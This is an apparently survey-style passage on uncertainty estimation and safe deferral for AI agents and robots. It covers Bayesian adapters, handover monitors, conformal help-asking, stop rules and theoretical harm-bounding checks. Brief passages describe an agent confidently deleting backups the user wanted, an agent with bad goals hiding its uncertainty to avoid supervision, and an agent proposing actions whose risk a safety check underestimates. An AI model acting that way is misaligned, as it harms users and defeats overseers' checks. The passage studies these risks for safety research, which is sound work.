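Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared these methods with Laplace approximations, dropout and ensembles of ten adapters. On a standard set of science questions, an ordinary adapter with temperature scaling was about as well calibrated as BLoB and TFB, and it needs one pass instead of ten. On a set of common-sense questions, the Bayesian adapters did better when there were few training examples, but the advantage disappeared as the training set grew. The Laplace version needed far more memory than the others on large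 models.

The researchers also added noise to medical images and asked a model with 8 billion weights questions about them. At the highest noise level, ordinary adapters still gave wrong answers with low entropy, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and the Laplace version were much less certain about theirs. Temperature scaling was again competitive, which is surprising because Ovadia and colleagues had found that it did worse than other methods as the shift grew. But this test measured only the average entropy of wrong answers. A method that made every answer less certain would do well on it without helping an agent decide when to stop.

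The Bayesian adapters had a clearer advantage when a model chose its own training examples, ten at a time. They chose by mutual information, while ordinary adapters chose by entropy. All the Bayesian adapters except the Laplace version ended up giving higher probabilities to correct answers than the ordinary adapters did. The methods also train differently, so this doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing better examples.

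Xiang, Li and Lu (2026), in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, avoid the repeated passes by placing a distribution over the last layer alone. Their method runs the language model once and then samples only that layer, which takes about a tenth as long as BLoB. To help the earlier layers keep different inputs apart, the method also uses an adapter whose directions of change stay perpendicular, since ordinary LoRA adapters tend to collapse towards a single direction. An optional Laplace step after variational training recalculates the distribution's spread.

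They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on science questions and also tested it on university chemistry. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points:

| Method | Science questions | University chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 8.3 | 28.7 |
| Laplace approximation over the adapter | 7.4 | 11.7 |
| BLoB | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| Variational last layer | 3.0 | 15.1 |
| Variational last layer with Laplace step | 2.3 | 10.3 |

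All the Bayesian methods considerably reduced overconfidence on unfamiliar questions. Xiang and colleagues credit the variational training more than the Laplace step for this, and say it is consistently better calibrated than a Laplace approximation over the same last layer. But in their university physics results, calibration error was higher with variational training alone (15.6 points) than with the Laplace approximation (13.8). The models answered only about half of the chemistry questions correctly, so an agent that needed a low error rate would have to decline most of them.

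### A robot policy compared with its demonstrations

Vision-language-action policies turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) tested whether one trained policy can provide an uncertainty score as useful as the disagreement between two. They used SmolVLA, a small policy of this type, and LIBERO, a simulation of a robot arm doing household tasks.

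Their method rescales the numbers that the policy computes internally for an observation into a vector $z$, and compares $z$ with the vectors for observations from the training demonstrations. The score is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process at $z$, with a prior variance of 1 and a small constant $\lambda$ in place of the noise variance. With a single demonstration, whose kernel value with the new observation is $k$, the score is $1 - k^2/(1+\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is 0.001, a kernel value of 0.9 gives a score of 0.19, and 0.5 gives 0.75.

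This is exact Bayesian inference over a hypothetical function of $z$, not over the policy's weights. The calculation does not use the robot's actions, so the score will be low for a scene that the demonstrations cover, even if the policy has learned to handle it badly. Like distance-aware networks, the method also misses any difference that the internal numbers do not preserve.

Keller and colleagues tested a context version, which reads the part of the policy that combines images and text, and a decoder version, which reads the part that produces movements. The main competitor was velocity-field disagreement, a score that Römer and colleagues had developed. SmolVLA produces a movement by starting from random noise and changing it in ten small steps. The score measures how differently two separately trained policies would change it.

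Each policy first learned from 1,437 demonstrations, which covered only three of the ten test tasks. A stronger policy, the supervisor, learned from demonstrations of all the tasks. For each task, the researchers ran both the weaker policy and the supervisor three times from each of 50 starting positions. They did this before and after the weaker policy received more demonstrations, and judged the scores in two ways.

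They first measured whether tasks with higher average uncertainty had lower success rates. Then they handed the most uncertain starts to the supervisor and compared the result with handing over at random and with the best possible choice in hindsight. If random handover raised success to 56%, the best choice raised it to 66%, and handover by uncertainty raised it to 61%, the uncertainty method would score 0.5, because it achieved half of the possible gain over random. The full measure combines these gains over every possible share of starts handed over.

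| Score | Policies needed | Rank correlation with task success | Handover, all starts | Handover, within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context version | 1 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Decoder version | 1 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 2 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Entropy of sampled actions | 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Number of demonstrations per task | – | 0.82 | 0.52 | – |

(The last column uses only the policies that had received additional demonstrations.)

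The single-policy scores matched the ensemble and took much less computing time. Scoring 500 starts took 0.8 minutes with the context version, 8.9 with the decoder version and 38.8 with the ensemble, or roughly 0.1, 1 and 5 seconds per start. The ensemble as implemented would therefore be too slow to check a moving robot at every step.

But counting the demonstrations for each task did at least as well as every score. Keller and colleagues conclude that these tests mostly measure how well a score identifies the tasks that the training data cover. Identifying those tasks is useful when nobody has labelled them, but it doesn't show that a score can pick out the dangerous starts within a task. Only the decoder version did better than chance at that, and only slightly. Part of the reason is that the same start often led to success in one run and failure in another, which accounted for 44% of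 the variance in outcomes after the additional demonstrations. Even choosing starts by the supervisor's observed advantage in one run scored only 0.27 on the other two.

To create clearer differences within tasks, the researchers trained new policies on all ten tasks and altered their inputs. The decoder version was very sensitive to wording. Its AUROC was 0.97 for detecting a single typing mistake in a word that did not name an object, compared with 0.82 for moving the target object by 10 centimetres and 0.62 for a 3-centimetre error in the robot's reported hand position. A threshold low enough to catch most of the moved objects would presumably also stop the robot for typing mistakes. Changes that were easier to detect tended to do more harm, but some changes in the scene that the decoder version detected only moderately well reduced success by about 40 percentage points, while others that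 it detected almost perfectly reduced it by less than 20.

Handing over to the supervisor worked much better when the task stayed the same but the start was altered, with a score of 0.46 for the decoder version and 0.40 for the ensemble. However, the supervisor had trained on the same kinds of alteration. With the wrist camera blacked out, the supervisor succeeded in half of the runs and the weaker policy in none. When something hid most of the target, the supervisor did 9 percentage points worse than the weaker policy, so handing over was a mistake no matter how accurate the alarm was.

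All these handovers took place before the robot moved. The researchers also altered inputs during runs and found average AUROCs of about 0.8 for both versions over the next 50 steps. They did not test whether an alarm would come before a failure or whether the supervisor could take over partway through a run.

### Monitors and planners that ask for help

Keller and colleagues list several other monitors that are designed for use during a run and do not need a second policy. One checks whether successive plans agree where they overlap in time, since a robot that keeps changing its plan may be lost. Another disturbs the policy's internal activations and measures how much its actions change, which resembles sampling the weights. Others estimate how common an observation is or train a failure detector on the policy's internal features. Action entropy is also used as a monitor, but it did poorly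 in the handover test and predicted failure within tasks no better than chance.

Few standard tests would show which of these monitors is best. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 benchmarks for agents that use computers or robots. Only three explicitly test whether the agent can tell if its action had the intended result, and five test whether it can predict the effects of an action.

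*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal calibration to decide when a robot whose next step comes from a language model should ask a person before acting. The model writes several possible steps as a multiple-choice question and gives each a probability. The robot keeps every option whose probability exceeds a threshold chosen from earlier cases with known answers. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

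Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and somebody asks for "the bowl" when there are two on the table. If the model gives the metal bowl 0.48 and the plastic one 0.41, both options remain and the robot asks which one to pick up. If it gives the metal bowl 0.97, the robot picks it up without asking, even if the person meant the plastic one. Calibration limits how often the correct option is missing from those that remain, for instance to 10% of cases. For tasks with several steps, the method calibrates on whole sequences so that the limit applies to the complete task.

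This method needs no posterior over weights. If the model's probabilities are poor, the robot has to ask more often. Like other conformal guarantees, its guarantee may fail in an unfamiliar home. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) tries to reduce unnecessary questions by giving the language model examples of reasoning about similar ambiguous requests before the conformal step.

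### Agreement among repeated answers

Language-model agents mostly use uncertainty scores that don't involve variational inference over the model's weights. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews agents that decline a task, search for information or ask a clarifying question when such a score is high. A common score measures how much a model's answers differ when it is asked the same question several times.

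Sampled answers have to be compared by meaning, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. If seven of ten answers mean Paris and three mean Lyon, the entropy over meanings is 0.61 nats. The answers differ because words are sampled at random from a model with one set of weights, not because they come from different sets of weights that fit the training data. A model that has learned a false fact from many documents may repeat it in all ten answers, and the entropy will then be zero.

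Actions are harder to group than answers. Lin and colleagues note that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences for the task. Moving a file to a recycle bin and deleting it permanently both remove it from a folder, but only the first is easy to undo.

### How uncertainty accumulates over a task

An agent that books a trip or repairs a program may take dozens of steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones. If each step has a 95% chance of success and the steps are independent, the probability that ten steps all succeed is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. If the steps are not independent, the probability could be anywhere from 0.50, if no two steps fail in the same run, to 0.95, if they all fail together.

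Lin and colleagues use a simple example to show that perfect calibration at every step isn't enough. Two steps each succeed with probability one half, and the agent reports exactly that. If both succeed when the same coin lands heads, the whole task succeeds half the time. If one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. The product of the confidences is one quarter in both cases. The general relation for two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

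$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2),$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if step $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise. Calibration at single steps does not determine the covariance. The product is also the wrong estimate for an agent that can repair its mistakes, since a failed step then need not ruin the task.

Zhang and colleagues describe two methods that try to carry uncertainty from one step to the next. SAUP gives more weight to the uncertainty of steps that matter more in their context. UProp separates the current step's uncertainty from the part inherited from earlier steps. However, longer runs tend to fail more often, so any score that adds up over steps can appear to predict failure merely because it grows with the number of steps.

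Lin and colleagues therefore compared agents' stated confidence with a forecast based only on the number of steps taken. In their main example, a language model with 32 billion weights answered 300 questions by searching through documents, taking at most six steps per question. It succeeded on 65.7% of them. At every step, it gave its confidence in that step and the probability that its final answer would be correct. The researchers compared these estimates, from all 954 steps, with the final results.

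The table includes the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). The AUROC here compares steps from successful runs with steps from failed ones.

| Forecast of success | Calibration error (points) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of a correct final answer | 12.5 | 0.251 | 0.59 |
| The same, recalibrated on other runs | 2.8 | 0.229 | 0.59 |
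| Product of the stated step confidences | 8.4 | 0.226 | 0.63 |

These warnings are weak, since a forecast of 50% at every step would have a Brier score of 0.25, about the same as the score for the agent's stated probability. Recalibration reduced the average gap between confidence and success but did not help distinguish successful runs from failed ones. It also left a gap of 26 points at the worst step position, far more than the small number of runs at some positions would explain. A threshold chosen from the average could therefore be badly wrong at particular steps.

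Across experiments with four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently beat the forecast based on the number of steps. Where it did not, a rule that stops the agent after a certain number of steps may work about as well as one based on its stated confidence. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. Lin and colleagues caution against generalising from these examples. In the main one, two thirds of the runs had exactly three steps, which leaves little room to study accumulation.

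None of these forecasts sampled the model's weights, so the experiment did not test Bayesian uncertainty. Some researchers have proposed that every part of an agent should report a posterior and that the agent should combine these posteriors using the rules of probability. Lin and colleagues classified 120 papers and found no agent system that does this. They did not search developers' product documentation, so their result does not show whether any deployed agent stops based on a Bayesian estimate.

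### Confident actions that the user did not intend

Even a perfect forecast of success at each step would not show whether the user wants that step. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent finds a large folder of old backups. The agent can predict with near certainty that a delete command will work and free the space. If training rewarded finishing such tasks, every sampled adapter may choose that command, leaving their disagreement close to zero. As with the moved coin in CoinRun, the model may have learned from the data a goal that matched the intended one only in familiar cases.

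An agent should ask the user when the request is ambiguous, search when it is missing a fact, and run a second check when a tool is unreliable. Lin and colleagues point out that the agent cannot determine which of these responses is right from a single uncertainty score. Asking a second agent may not help, because two models with similar training can make the same mistake.

In one robot experiment, Keller and colleagues came close to testing this problem by changing the instruction during a run to a negated version that began with "do not". A score based only on the instruction's wording detected every change, because the wording was unfamiliar. Disagreement between two policies had an AUROC of only 0.63, so it often gave little indication that the user now wanted the opposite.

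## When stopping or asking for help keeps an agent safe

An alarm prevents harm only if the agent can still reach a safe state when it goes off. A car that halts needs a distance of

$$d = v\,t_0 + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t_0$ the delay before it brakes and $a$ the deceleration. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), braking at 6 m/s² takes 5 seconds and 75 metres even without any delay. Smoothing the uncertainty score could delay the alarm by 0.75 seconds, which adds 22.5 metres. If an obstacle comes into view 80 metres ahead, a car that brakes at once stops 5 metres short of it. The car with the delay hits it at about 14.5 metres per second.

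A test of a stopping rule should compare the time between the alarm and the accident with the time the fallback needs. In CoinRun, a warning one step before a fall was useless because the agent was already in the air. Chen and colleagues count a robot's action as feasible only if the robot can complete it in the time available.

Software agents have a similar problem. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and deletes each one from the old database before writing it to the new one. If it stops between the two operations, the record is lost. Engineers can group such operations so that either all of them take effect or none do, and let the agent stop only between groups.

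### The minimal risk condition

A stopped car can still be in danger. On a motorway, a driver coming up behind it at 30 metres per second with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds needs 120 metres to stop. Rules for automated driving therefore specify what the car should do after it ends a trip early. SAE International, an engineering society, defines a minimal risk condition in its standard J3016 as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the failure and the road, the car may stop in its lane, pull out of traffic or drive itself back to a depot. Under the standard, some systems may rely on a person to take over, while more automated ones must reach the minimal risk condition by themselves.

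United Nations Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts to stop the car, unless there is a severe failure. It then normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². A car that travels at 30 metres per second for those ten seconds and then brakes at that limit takes 17.5 seconds and more than 400 metres to stop after the request.

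An alarm based on posterior uncertainty makes those ten seconds difficult, because the car has to keep driving while it waits, and the predictions of the network that normally steers it have just become unreliable. The designer therefore needs a way to hold the lane and brake that does not depend on that network. Designers also restrict such systems to particular roads, speeds and weather, which makes it easier for the car to reach a minimal risk condition.

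### Choosing a fallback

Standing still is the simplest fallback, and it suits slow robots that nobody will run into. A faster vehicle can keep moving safely under a simple controller, as Richter and Roy's robot did with its cautious behaviour. The controller has to work where the learned network does not, which is plausible if it only measures the distance to the nearest surface and slows the vehicle down. But it may share the network's sensors, and a laser scanner can miss a glass door just as a camera can.

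An expert can handle situations that no simple controller covers, but may not be available immediately, so an agent that relies on one also needs a safe way to wait. If 24 agents each call for help once an hour and calls take two minutes on average, their supervisor is busy 80% of the time. If the calls also arrive independently and vary in length as simple queueing models assume, an agent waits eight minutes on average. If fog makes all 24 agents call at once, the last one waits about 46 minutes.

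Language-model agents can quit a task. Plaut describes an experiment in which Bonagiri and colleagues tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks that involved using software tools. Their prompt told the agent to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. This raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. A prompt that just mentioned the option of quitting raised safety by 0.17. The researchers did not test a prompt that asked for safety without mentioning quitting, so it is unclear how much the option itself contributed. Another language model assigned the scores, and the experiment did not use a Bayesian posterior.

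### When the agent cannot tell what has gone wrong

The agent can also respond to an alarm by gathering information. *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (Banerjee and Goan, 2026) describes a wheeled robot that drifts off course because either its position estimate is wrong or a wheel is loose. The robot must know how its wheels behave to estimate its position from its movements, but it must know its position to diagnose the wheel, and standing still does not resolve this.

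A small test movement might help a robot work out why it is not where it expected to be. Suppose it finds itself 10 centimetres too far to the left and drives another metre in a straight line. The error stays at 10 centimetres if the position estimate was wrong from the start, but grows if a wheel is loose. The robot should only try this where the movement is safe, so not next to a staircase.

Banerjee and Goan used a simulated two-legged walker to test how much performance falls when some sensor readings are hidden and the dynamics also change. In one severe case, hiding readings reduced performance by 19% and changing the dynamics reduced it by 27%, but both together reduced it by 77%, more than the sum of 46%. The combined loss exceeded the sum by more than 5% of normal performance in only about 13% of the 120 configurations. That share was 23% when the walker's actions took effect late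 and 9% otherwise.

They propose that the agent switch to diagnostic movements when the mutual information between its position and its dynamics is high. They cannot compute this directly, so they use a score that adds uncertainty about the dynamics to uncertainty about the position. The score is high whenever both uncertainties are high, even if the two are unrelated. The position term also uses the share of hidden sensors and the length of the delay, which the researchers knew but a robot with an unexpected fault would not. With both problems present, the score averaged 0.496, just below the 0.5 threshold for the most serious category, although it spiked well above that before some falls.

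### How often an agent has to ask

Asking for help is practical only if the agent can eventually do it rarely. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove when this is possible. At each of $T$ steps, an agent sees an input $x_t$ and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let $\mu_t(x, y)$ be the probability that action $y$ avoids a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, given that none has happened so far. The agent's probability of surviving all the steps is the product of these numbers, and its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the mentor's:

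$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

A mentor's answer in one situation can help with a new input only if the two are related in some way. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which means that copying the mentor's action from another input $x'$ changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe on input $x$ by at most $L\|x - x'\|$. For instance, a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray and a 3.1-millimetre one probably need the same treatment.

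Even with this assumption, in the general case the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero as $T$ grows. This means that in some environments the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to. The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into $f$ equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other has a small risk that peaks at $L/(2f)$ in the middle. A separate coin flip for each section determines which action is safe, so an answer in one section gives the agent no information about the others.

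With a million steps, 10,000 sections and $L = 1$, a wrong action has an average risk of one in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. It will be wrong on about 450,000 steps, and its probability of surviving them all is about $e^{-11.25}$, or one in 77,000. The number of sections has to grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps. With as many sections as steps, each mistake would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would have about a 78% chance of surviving.

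The result reverses if the mentor's policy is learnable. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and has a finite VC dimension. With two actions, the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the policies can assign actions in every combination. The inputs must also not be too concentrated in small regions. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero.

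The algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor on randomly chosen questions. It normally follows a policy drawn according to these weights, but asks for help if the mentor has never chosen the proposed action at an input within a distance $r$ of the current one. The proof multiplies a bound on the number of mistakes by a bound on the loss from each. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance rule limits the loss from each to $Lr$, because the agent acts without help only if the mentor chose the same action at a nearby input. Shrinking $r$ as $T$ grows makes the product approach zero, while the number of questions still grows more slowly than $T$.

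The convergence can be extremely slow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for inputs with $n$ dimensions, the bound on regret shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the bound on questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Over a million steps, the bounds are 0.01 for regret and questions on 10% of steps with one dimension, and 0.52 and 72% with ten. An actual agent could do much better, but the bounds guarantee almost nothing for camera images with thousands of pixels. Distances can be measured between learned features instead of pixels, as long as similar features call for similar actions. Plaut acknowledges that it is unrealistic to assume the agent can compute such distances perfectly.

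The algorithm uses no posterior. Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian inference because it is hard to compute in complex environments, though they think it would be premature to abandon it. If a threshold on variational uncertainty replaced the distance rule, the limit on the risk from a mistake would hold only if the mentor had given a nearby answer wherever uncertainty was low. The mean-field networks that Foong and colleagues examined can have low uncertainty halfway between two distant clusters, where the mentor would have given no nearby answer. If the clusters are one unit apart and $L = 1$, a mistake there could carry a 50% risk of catastrophe. The distance rule with $r = 0.01$ would limit the risk from any mistake to 1%.

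### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, keep the Bayesian posterior but put it over complete models of the world, which predict observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a number $\beta$ that the designer picks. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case, that is, the highest value of

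$$\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is this set of models and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected future reward of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is correct.

The agent decides whether to defer to its mentor by sampling one model of the world and one of the mentor, then calculating how much reward the mentor would get. The mentor acts if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case reward is zero. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent's plausible models disagree, so its worst-case reward is low and it is more likely to defer.

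Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the agent's models, that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor, and that actual rewards never fall below some small positive number. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring approaches zero. The proof relies on each model either losing its posterior probability or coming to make the same predictions as the true one along the path the agent follows. The worst case among the top models therefore approaches the truth.

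The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any event up to a chosen level of complexity, there is a set of models and a $\beta$ such that, with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, the agent never causes the event for the first time, though the mentor might. The designer does not have to define the event, which could be a disaster that nobody has thought of.

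To see why this could work, suppose the true model has a probability of 96% and a gloomy model has 4%. The gloomy model makes the same predictions as the true one until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can therefore change the ratio of 24 to 1. With $\beta = 0.95$, the true model is enough by itself, so the agent ignores the gloomy one. With $\beta = 0.97$, the agent has to include both, and it avoids the event. More complicated events have less probable gloomy models, so avoiding them requires a $\beta$ closer to 1.

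Pessimism could also help when the goal is ambiguous. If the plausible models in CoinRun included both "reach the coin" and "reach the wall", the agent would get the best worst-case outcome by collecting the coin on the way to the wall, so it would not need to stop.

A variational posterior would probably lose the gloomy model. If the approximation matches the 96% part of the posterior perfectly and gives the other 4% no probability at all, its divergence from the posterior is only

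$$-\ln 0.96 \approx 0.04 \text{ nats}.$$

Keeping the gloomy model therefore improves the training objective very little. A single bell curve that covered both models would also have to cover the improbable weight settings between them, which would usually worsen the objective by more than keeping the gloomy model improves it. Once the approximation has dropped the model, no value of $\beta$ can restore it.

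Even the exact agent is only theoretical, because nobody can compute its posterior. Cohen, writing on the AI Alignment Forum as michaelcohen (2020), worries that practical approximations might invalidate the safety results. He suggests an adversary that searches for a simple model that fits past observations but predicts a bad outcome for the agent's plan. Random samples from the posterior would include such models only by chance.

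He also does not know how useful the agent would be at a $\beta$ high enough for people to trust it. Rohin Shah concludes in a comment on the post that the agent might always defer to the mentor. The theorem rules that out in the limit but does not specify how long the agent needs, so it could still defer for as long as it is in use.

### Rejecting actions by their worst plausible risk

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a separate check that can reject an agent's actions. The true probability of harm is unknown because nobody knows which theory of the world is correct, so they look for an upper bound on it using theories that the data have not ruled out.

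Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and predict that an action causes harm with probability 1%, 5% and 50%, respectively. The expected-cost rule would use the weighted average, 6.7%, which is far too low if the third theory is correct. Bengio and colleagues instead pick the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The three products are 0.007, 0.01 and 0.05, so they pick the third theory and get a bound of 50% on the probability of harm.

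If the observations are independent draws from the true theory $\tau^*$, which has a positive prior probability, this bound is valid once there are enough data. From some point on, $\tau^*$ has the highest posterior probability. Write $P(\tau)$ for a theory's posterior probability and $h(\tau)$ for the harm it predicts. Then

$$P(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau) \ge P(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau) \ge P(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*).$$

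Dividing by $P(\tau^*)$ gives $h(\tilde\tau) \ge h(\tau^*)$, so the chosen theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one. The result does not establish how much data is enough.

An agent's observations are not independent, because they depend on its earlier actions. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that $1/P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the posterior probability of the true theory, does not rise on average as data arrive from that theory. The probability that such a quantity ever grows to 20 times its starting value is at most 5%, so with probability at least 95%, the true theory's posterior never falls below a twentieth of its prior.

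The check then keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. The bound is the highest harm that any of the remaining theories predicts. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the check keeps all three theories in the example, and the bound is 50%. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.15 removes the last theory and lowers the bound to 5%. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at every step with probability at least $1 - \delta$. In practice, nobody knows that prior probability, because nobody knows which theory is true.

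One experiment tested the check on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers and 1,024 possible theories about the rewards. A reward above a certain limit made the machine explode. With $\alpha$ near 1, the check rejected few actions and the agent often died early. With $\alpha$ near 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. At intermediate values, the check performed about as well as one that used the average probability of harm.

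A guarantee with $\delta = 0.05$ would require an $\alpha$ below $0.05/1024$, or about 0.00005, and at values that small the agent does almost nothing. The simple average was a strong competitor in this test, but the posterior was exact and the true theory was always among the candidates, and an average should do well under those conditions.

The argument about $1/P(\tau^*)$ does not apply to a variational posterior, because it depends on exact updates by Bayes' rule, and an approximation can reduce the probability of the true theory to almost nothing. Sampling can also miss improbable theories. Even with the exact posterior, it takes about 60,000 samples to have a 95% chance of drawing a theory with a probability of 0.00005 at least once, and McAllister's car used a hundred. Bengio and colleagues list approximation errors as an open problem and worry that an agent could learn to propose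 actions whose risk the check underestimates.

### The case for caution, and its price

Too many stops can cause more accidents than they prevent. Suppose an alarm averts one crash in every 10,000 kilometres of motorway driving, and each stop has a 0.1% chance of causing a rear-end crash. A thousand false stops over that distance, or one every 10 kilometres, would cancel the benefit. For a car that travels at 30 metres per second and makes four decisions a second, that is a false-alarm rate of about one in 1,300 decisions.

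Plaut still argues for caution, because an agent can often reduce its uncertainty before it does something irreparable. One objection is that there may be too many agents for people to supervise, even if the agents ask for help only when they are unsure. He replies that nobody should use agents for high-stakes tasks without at least partial supervision. He expects commercial pressure to lead people to do so anyway, so he also studies agents that have nobody to ask.

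Liaw and Plaut studied an agent that chooses between acting and a safe fallback that earns nothing. The agent knows how far each situation is from its training, but not how well its policy works there. It uses the fallback beyond a certain distance from its training, and also within that distance wherever it has learned that acting does harm. They proved that as the planned run gets longer and this distance is increased, the agent's average shortfall compared with the best possible policy approaches zero. The proof requires situations to arrive independently and rewards to change gradually with distance. A cliff edge would violate the second assumption, because one more step changes the reward sharply.

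Another objection is that an agent with bad goals would hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut replies that he intends the method for training agents to be uncertain about their objective, which gives them a reason to ask, and not for monitoring agents with bad goals. This helps only if training preserves that uncertainty.

An experiment with CoinRun suggests that detecting unfamiliarity may not help an agent decide when to ask for help. Plaut reports that he and his colleagues moved the coin and let the agent hand over the rest of the level to a mentor. Neither ensemble disagreement nor Deep SVDD did better than asking at random at the start of a level. Asking when the agent's highest action probability was low did better, but the best method was to ask with a fixed probability at every step. An agent that runs past the coin stays in the level longer, so it gets more chances to ask.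 This works because the agent loses only time by missing the coin. If reaching the wall were fatal, many of those requests would come too late.
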